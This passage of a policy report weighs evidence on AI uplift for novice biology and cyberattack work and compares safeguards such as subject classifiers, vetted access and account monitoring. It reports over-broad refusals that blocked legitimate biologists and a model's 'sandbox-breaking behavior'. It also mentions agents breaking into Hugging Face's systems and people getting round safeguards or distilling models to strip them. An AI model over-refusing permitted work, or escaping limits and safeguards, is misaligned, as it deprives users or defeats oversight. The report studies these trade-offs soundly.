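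Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

A difference of that size could matter if many people tried. Among 100 people attempting the core tasks, about 12 would succeed instead of 7. Those who succeeded would still not have a weapon, because the trial left out many parts of a dangerous programme, such as obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project.

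Participants had a free, well-stocked laboratory, which would make the work easier than in a real attempt, but they could work only 20 hours a week for eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home. A determined group could continue for a year, so the long stretches of failure that ended most participants' chances in the trial would only delay it. Dennis concluded roughly the same about inexperienced weapons designers.

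Experts had thought that growing cells would be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells, which people usually learn from someone more experienced. More than half of the novices in the group without AI managed it within a few weeks using only the internet, so for this task at least, people could succeed without a teacher.

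### Why the advice helped so little

Some of what the novices needed was hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, even though people with AI used the models more often than any one website. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn physical technique better by watching it. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

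Participants may also have used the models badly. Although models can now diagnose problems from photographs, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. The METR author thinks many participants were slow to learn to use AI well, so the trial may underestimate what more practised users could do.

It is unclear whether using the models more would have been enough. Neither heavier users nor those who uploaded more images were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But in AISI's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard tasks. Neither finding shows the effect of extra use, because participants might ask more questions if they are keen, and so also practise more, or if they keep failing.

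The advice itself was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) studied the step of the trial in which participants chose which items to combine and by what method, done entirely on a computer before any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this step as having chosen correctly, because the right items were among those they had requested.

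However, many had requested several items, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose laboratory work could have succeeded, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the physical part was therefore up to 41% (12/29), compared with 21% (12/56) in the original count.

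If all 60 had started with the right choice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The task was also only one of the three in the core sequence. Still, the estimate suggests that bad advice caused some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill, and better models could correct that advice even if novices' manual skill stayed the same.

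The result also fits the earlier point about false leads. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A novice who requests the wrong materials sooner then wastes the saved time in the laboratory.

### A trial with cyberattacks

If manual skill were the main reason that AI helped so little in the laboratory, novices should gain more from it in cyberattacks, which take place entirely on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test this. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people a series of security challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Some participants were novices and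 others had technical backgrounds, but the study focused on people less skilled than expert attackers.

The challenges included three complete attacks, each with several stages. AI generally made no significant difference to how many people completed them. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, so their results are weak evidence of how much AI helped and could hide an improvement.

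On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. All these estimates are uncertain. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, the speed comparison would also understate how much time AI saved.

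The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without improving their performance equally at every later stage. In the laboratory trial, too, people with AI were more likely to start tasks. Helping more people start would matter most if they mainly lacked persistence, and less if later stages stopped nearly all of them.

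This trial makes it harder to explain the laboratory result by a lack of manual skill alone, because its participants did no physical work and AI still did not clearly help them complete a whole attack. They may have been unable to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers or manage several stages at once. Safeguards also blocked at least one request from half of the participants with AI, so the same models might have helped more without safeguards.

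Agents could avoid some of these difficulties, because a person who hands over a task does not have to understand and carry out each piece of advice. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months. Trials of assistants may therefore underestimate what a novice could achieve with an agent, especially since models in Zhang and colleagues' study often did better alone than the novices using them.

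### What newer models might change

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved considerably since then. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and that the older models handled badly written questions much less well. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. But their evidence concerns the quality of the advice, which people would still have to turn into laboratory results.

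No one appears to have published a finished laboratory trial with 2026 models. The first such laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Four new leading models came out while it was under way, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are a good guide. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

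After learning the result, the forecasters expected only a small improvement. Parry and colleagues asked them to predict the result if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with new models, and their median prediction for the AI group was 7%. They predicted 11% for a repeat in 2030. These predictions could be too low, since AI has often improved faster on tests than forecasters expected, though these forecasters' predictions for the first trial were too high.

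The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, deliberately or by accident, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's result, although 30 did not change their estimate and nine raised it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did, their median estimate was 0.7%. They evidently thought that such trials were relevant, but that the danger depended on much more than novices' laboratory skills.

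Developers have mostly published tests of written plans. Zhang and colleagues report that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons in Anthropic's trials, and that this contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced groups can pay for equipment and trained staff, so this warning is compatible with novices gaining little in a laboratory.

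Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another developer. Reflection scored the plans on 14 points that a laboratory would need to get right. Novices with Beam scored lower, and the company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because one unusual participant had a large effect on a small sample, and comparing two models does not show how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

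Trials with novices are also weak evidence about organised groups, whose trained staff can ask better questions and recognise more wrong answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although both gains could be due to chance. The METR author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed standard of success for work that nobody has done before.

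A novice might also leave the laboratory work to others. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site and Zhang studies, describes a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that AI systems have already planned and run some physical experiments by themselves. But a commercial laboratory would see what the customer had ordered and could refuse the work, and a secret programme that bought its own equipment would need people who could keep it running. To measure how much difference this route makes, researchers would have to compare novices with and without AI on the whole process, from design to working result.

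## Whether legitimate users can be helped and dangerous programmes refused

A question about a faulty pump reads the same whether the pump belongs to a power station or a weapons plant. A student, a vaccine company and a secret biological programme would all describe a contaminated cell culture in much the same words. The person asking may not know what the project is for. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it made a similar point about cybersecurity and biology, saying the answers that help professionals could also help malicious users.

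AI providers must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the subject of a question, the user's identity or the account's history. This evidence is often misleading, and malicious users are so rare that most of the people it points to will be innocent.

### Few malicious users among many

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious users and 1% of legitimate ones. Among 100,000 users, it would block about 1,000 legitimate users and have a 90% chance of blocking the malicious one. On average, it would block about 1,100 legitimate users for each malicious user it blocked.

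Catching more malicious users hardly improves the ratio. A filter that caught all of them would still block 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious one. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, because it lowers the ratio from 1,100 to about 110.

Whether 1,100 blocked users is too many depends on what each block costs and what the filter prevents. If each blocked user loses an hour worth $50, the total cost is about $55,000. If stopping one malicious user lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in ten million, the expected benefit is $100,000, which exceeds the cost. But if half of the malicious users could get equally good help elsewhere, the benefit falls to $50,000, slightly less than the cost. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. For an ordinary pump fault, though, a blocked user could probably find the answer in a manual or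 from another model.

Providers, suppliers and governments have four main ways to make the distinction.

| Approach | Whom it is most likely to stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by subject | People who need advanced help in that subject | Worse answers for everyone else in the field |
| Vetted access | People who cannot show a legitimate reason | Exclusion of honest users who do not qualify |
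| Monitoring an account over time | People whose questions form a suspicious pattern | Loss of privacy |
| Controls on materials, equipment and orders | Programmes that must buy what they need | Checks and delays for suppliers and laboratories |

### Refusal by subject

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks and partly because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research.

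According to Anthropic, the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average doesn't show how unevenly they affect users. A biologist might run into them every day, even though most people would never notice them. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models.

The company has since narrowed the blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, intervened 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2, released in November. If the two figures are comparable, only about 9% of the original biology blocks remain (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic says the safeguards in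 Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. If those in 5.1 were also as robust as the original ones, most of the blocks in June inconvenienced researchers for little benefit.

Refusing questions by subject works poorly for troubleshooting. It can block a hospital's question about a contaminated culture while allowing a weapons plant's question about a pump. Passing questions to a weaker model limits help with advanced research more than help with common faults. Leading models already outscored experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions in 2025, so a slightly older model can still give good advice on those faults.

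Determined people can sometimes get round safeguards. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, although the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

### Vetted access

A provider can remove some safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for members of the company's trusted access programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 and, according to Help Net Security, recently expanded both programmes.

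OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Astra, whose general version refuses some cybersecurity requests. In November 2026 the company gave selected security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. By default, API requests to the model must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* adds that customers face stricter identity and account security requirements.

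Vetting can remove many of a filter's false alarms. If 600 of the 1,000 legitimate users in the earlier example can prove that they work in the field, only 400 remain blocked, or about 440 for each malicious user caught. But confirming where someone works doesn't show what they will do with the answers. The check is most likely to exclude lone novices, who don't belong to a laboratory or security firm, and less likely to exclude people working for a state, which has real universities and companies of its own.

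Honest users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June 2026, an American export order shut down some versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their preview access. Later that month, the American government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

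Users who get access seem to make good use of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA used the company's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and that fixes now exist for all four. In a wider review of 27 software projects with several AI models, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. These figures do not show how many flaws the same teams would have found with an unrestricted model. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's own test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and the less restricted Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%. The gap may be wider for undiscovered flaws.

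This approach works best for a few powerful functions that a limited number of professionals need. OpenAI can check the thousands of security professionals in its Daybreak access programme, but it could not reasonably check every technician who needs help with a tripped pump.

### Monitoring an account over time

A provider can learn almost nothing about a person from one question about a failed culture, but it may learn more from a long series of questions. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 users is malicious, and that the provider can recognise questions that malicious users are three times as likely as legitimate users to ask. One such question raises the odds that a user is malicious to only 3 in 100,000, so the user is still almost certainly legitimate. Ten such questions raise the original odds by a factor of 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000, which gives a 37% chance that the user is malicious.

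If a reviewer needs half an hour to examine each flagged account, she would spend about 550 hours finding each malicious user with the original filter. Examining only accounts with a 37% chance of being malicious would cut that to less than an hour and a half, because roughly one in three of them would be malicious.

However, the calculation assumes that each question provides new evidence. A vaccine laboratory might ask all ten because it studies a dangerous virus. Once the provider knows that, the other nine questions add very little. Monitoring therefore works better with vetting, because the provider can compare an account's questions with the work its owner described.

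In June, Anthropic introduced a rule requiring it to keep all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar or greater ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log any human access to the data and not to train models on it. Longer retention would reveal more about slow projects but also expose more of customers' private work.

Many businesses dislike even 30 days of data retention. A plant that asks about a fault may have to reveal its designs or its security weaknesses. The consultancy Forrester also raised the concern, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, that safety monitoring brings a provider closer to giving the government a view of its customers' data. Anthropic is now testing a system that automatically monitors data in the customer's own infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that eligible customers can use the new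 models without any retention until they adopt this system.

### Controls on materials, equipment and orders

Suppliers and governments can also watch what a programme buys, without knowing which AI model it uses or whether it uses one at all. The base rate is also more favourable. Suppose a specialised machine has 2,000 buyers, one of whom is malicious. The same filter, which catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, would flag about 20 legitimate buyers and probably the malicious one, few enough that a supplier could telephone them all. That is about 22 false alarms for each malicious buyer caught, instead of 1,100.

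The advantage disappears for widely bought goods. A dangerous programme may use the same model of pump as a brewery, so a supplier can learn no more from an order for spare parts than from a question about the fault. Cyberattacks require hardly any physical goods. In biology, many materials have civilian uses, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed out. Nuclear work is the easiest to control because it needs scarce material that inspectors already look for.

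Biology does allow some checks. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests expanding such measures and cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told officials in May to revise or replace the screening rules. The next president can easily change rules that rest on executive orders, and a supplier in another country may not have to follow them.

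Legitimate laboratories also have to spend time and money on these controls. But the controls do not make an assistant less useful to a technician, and they still apply after someone has obtained advice from a model with no safeguards.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner thinks governments cannot indefinitely prevent dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Developing an ability for the first time may take an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. She compares this with a world in which, unlike in ours, a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

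Toner proposes using the delay instead. The "adaptation buffer" is the time between when an ability appears in leading models and when it spreads to models anyone can obtain. During that time, people know roughly what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also urged more work on adaptation alongside limits on what AI systems can do.

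AI companies have taken up similar ideas. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window". Anthropic says it wants its restricted cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, to push institutions to prepare for the cheap models with powerful cyber abilities that it expects soon. Both companies sell access to the models that defenders would use during the window, so they also have a commercial interest in the argument.

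Safeguards on leading models must work to create a buffer before a dangerous ability spreads, and defenders must use that time to prepare. If the buffer lasts six months, but organisations take two months to recognise a new danger and another six to install defences, they are still exposed for two months after the ability has spread. Installing defences one month faster would reduce that exposure as much as extending the buffer by one month.

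Providers can lengthen the buffer by making their models harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says its techniques in Fable 5.2 reduced the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Copying won't necessarily take ten times as long, because developers have other ways to improve their models.

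### How far open-weight models lag

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, it can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. The UK's AISI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, have both estimated the lag.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
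| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber ability | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models to June 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its range on two kinds of test. On short tests of particular skills, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many stages, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these simulations and regards them as weaker evidence.

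Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes the October estimate, which is for the newer GLM-5.3. That estimate is higher than the bottom of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference does not mean that the gap has widened. Epoch AI's four-month average for overall ability combines many tests and could also hide longer lags in particular subjects. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

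Past lags between closed and open-weight models may also be a poor guide to the next one. Two closed models that appeared in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match these jumps as quickly as they matched earlier advances.

None of these figures measures help with broken machinery or failed biology experiments. The closest is the furniture test, in which models reason about photographs of three IKEA builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, which suggests advice based on pictures is improving quickly, though assembling a bookcase is much simpler than repairing a vacuum system.

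If open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar time in biology, they have probably already caught up on ordinary laboratory troubleshooting. Even with a ten-month lag, by autumn 2026 they would have matched the closed models that outscored experts in late 2025. Safeguards on the newest models would then restrict only advice that is better than what anyone can already get from an open-weight model.

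A six-month delay also affects some programmes more than others. A five-year weapons programme can wait for an open-weight model and still use it for most of the work. A group planning a cyberattack may lose its chance, because defenders could fix the flaw in the meantime. However, defenders have to get the fix to users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

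### Whether restrictions cost more than they save

Some critics think restrictions mostly hurt defenders. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report, says some security researchers feel OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, makes a similar case for openness in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more.

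Restrictions can also drive legitimate users away. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If they move to a model without monitoring, the provider loses business and sees less of what people are doing. Open-weight models also have advantages for a plant with confidential records, because the plant can run them privately and no provider can change or withdraw them.

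Papadatos, whom The Next Web also quotes, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, so giving both sides the same tool at the same time favours the attacker. The refusals in RAND's cyberattack trial are some evidence that safeguards at least hinder people, though the trial did not test how much harm they prevented. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes OpenAI's attempt to reduce the burden on defenders by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

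Toner opposes permanent restrictions but supports delaying wide access for months or years while people prepare. Her position makes a much stronger case for restricting the few functions where closed models are clearly ahead than for blocking ordinary laboratory questions that an open-weight model can answer. She also warns that the delay may be too short if several new dangers appear within a few years.

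Her approach requires governments to know when an ability has spread, which means testing open-weight models as well as closed ones. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain leading models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open-source models.
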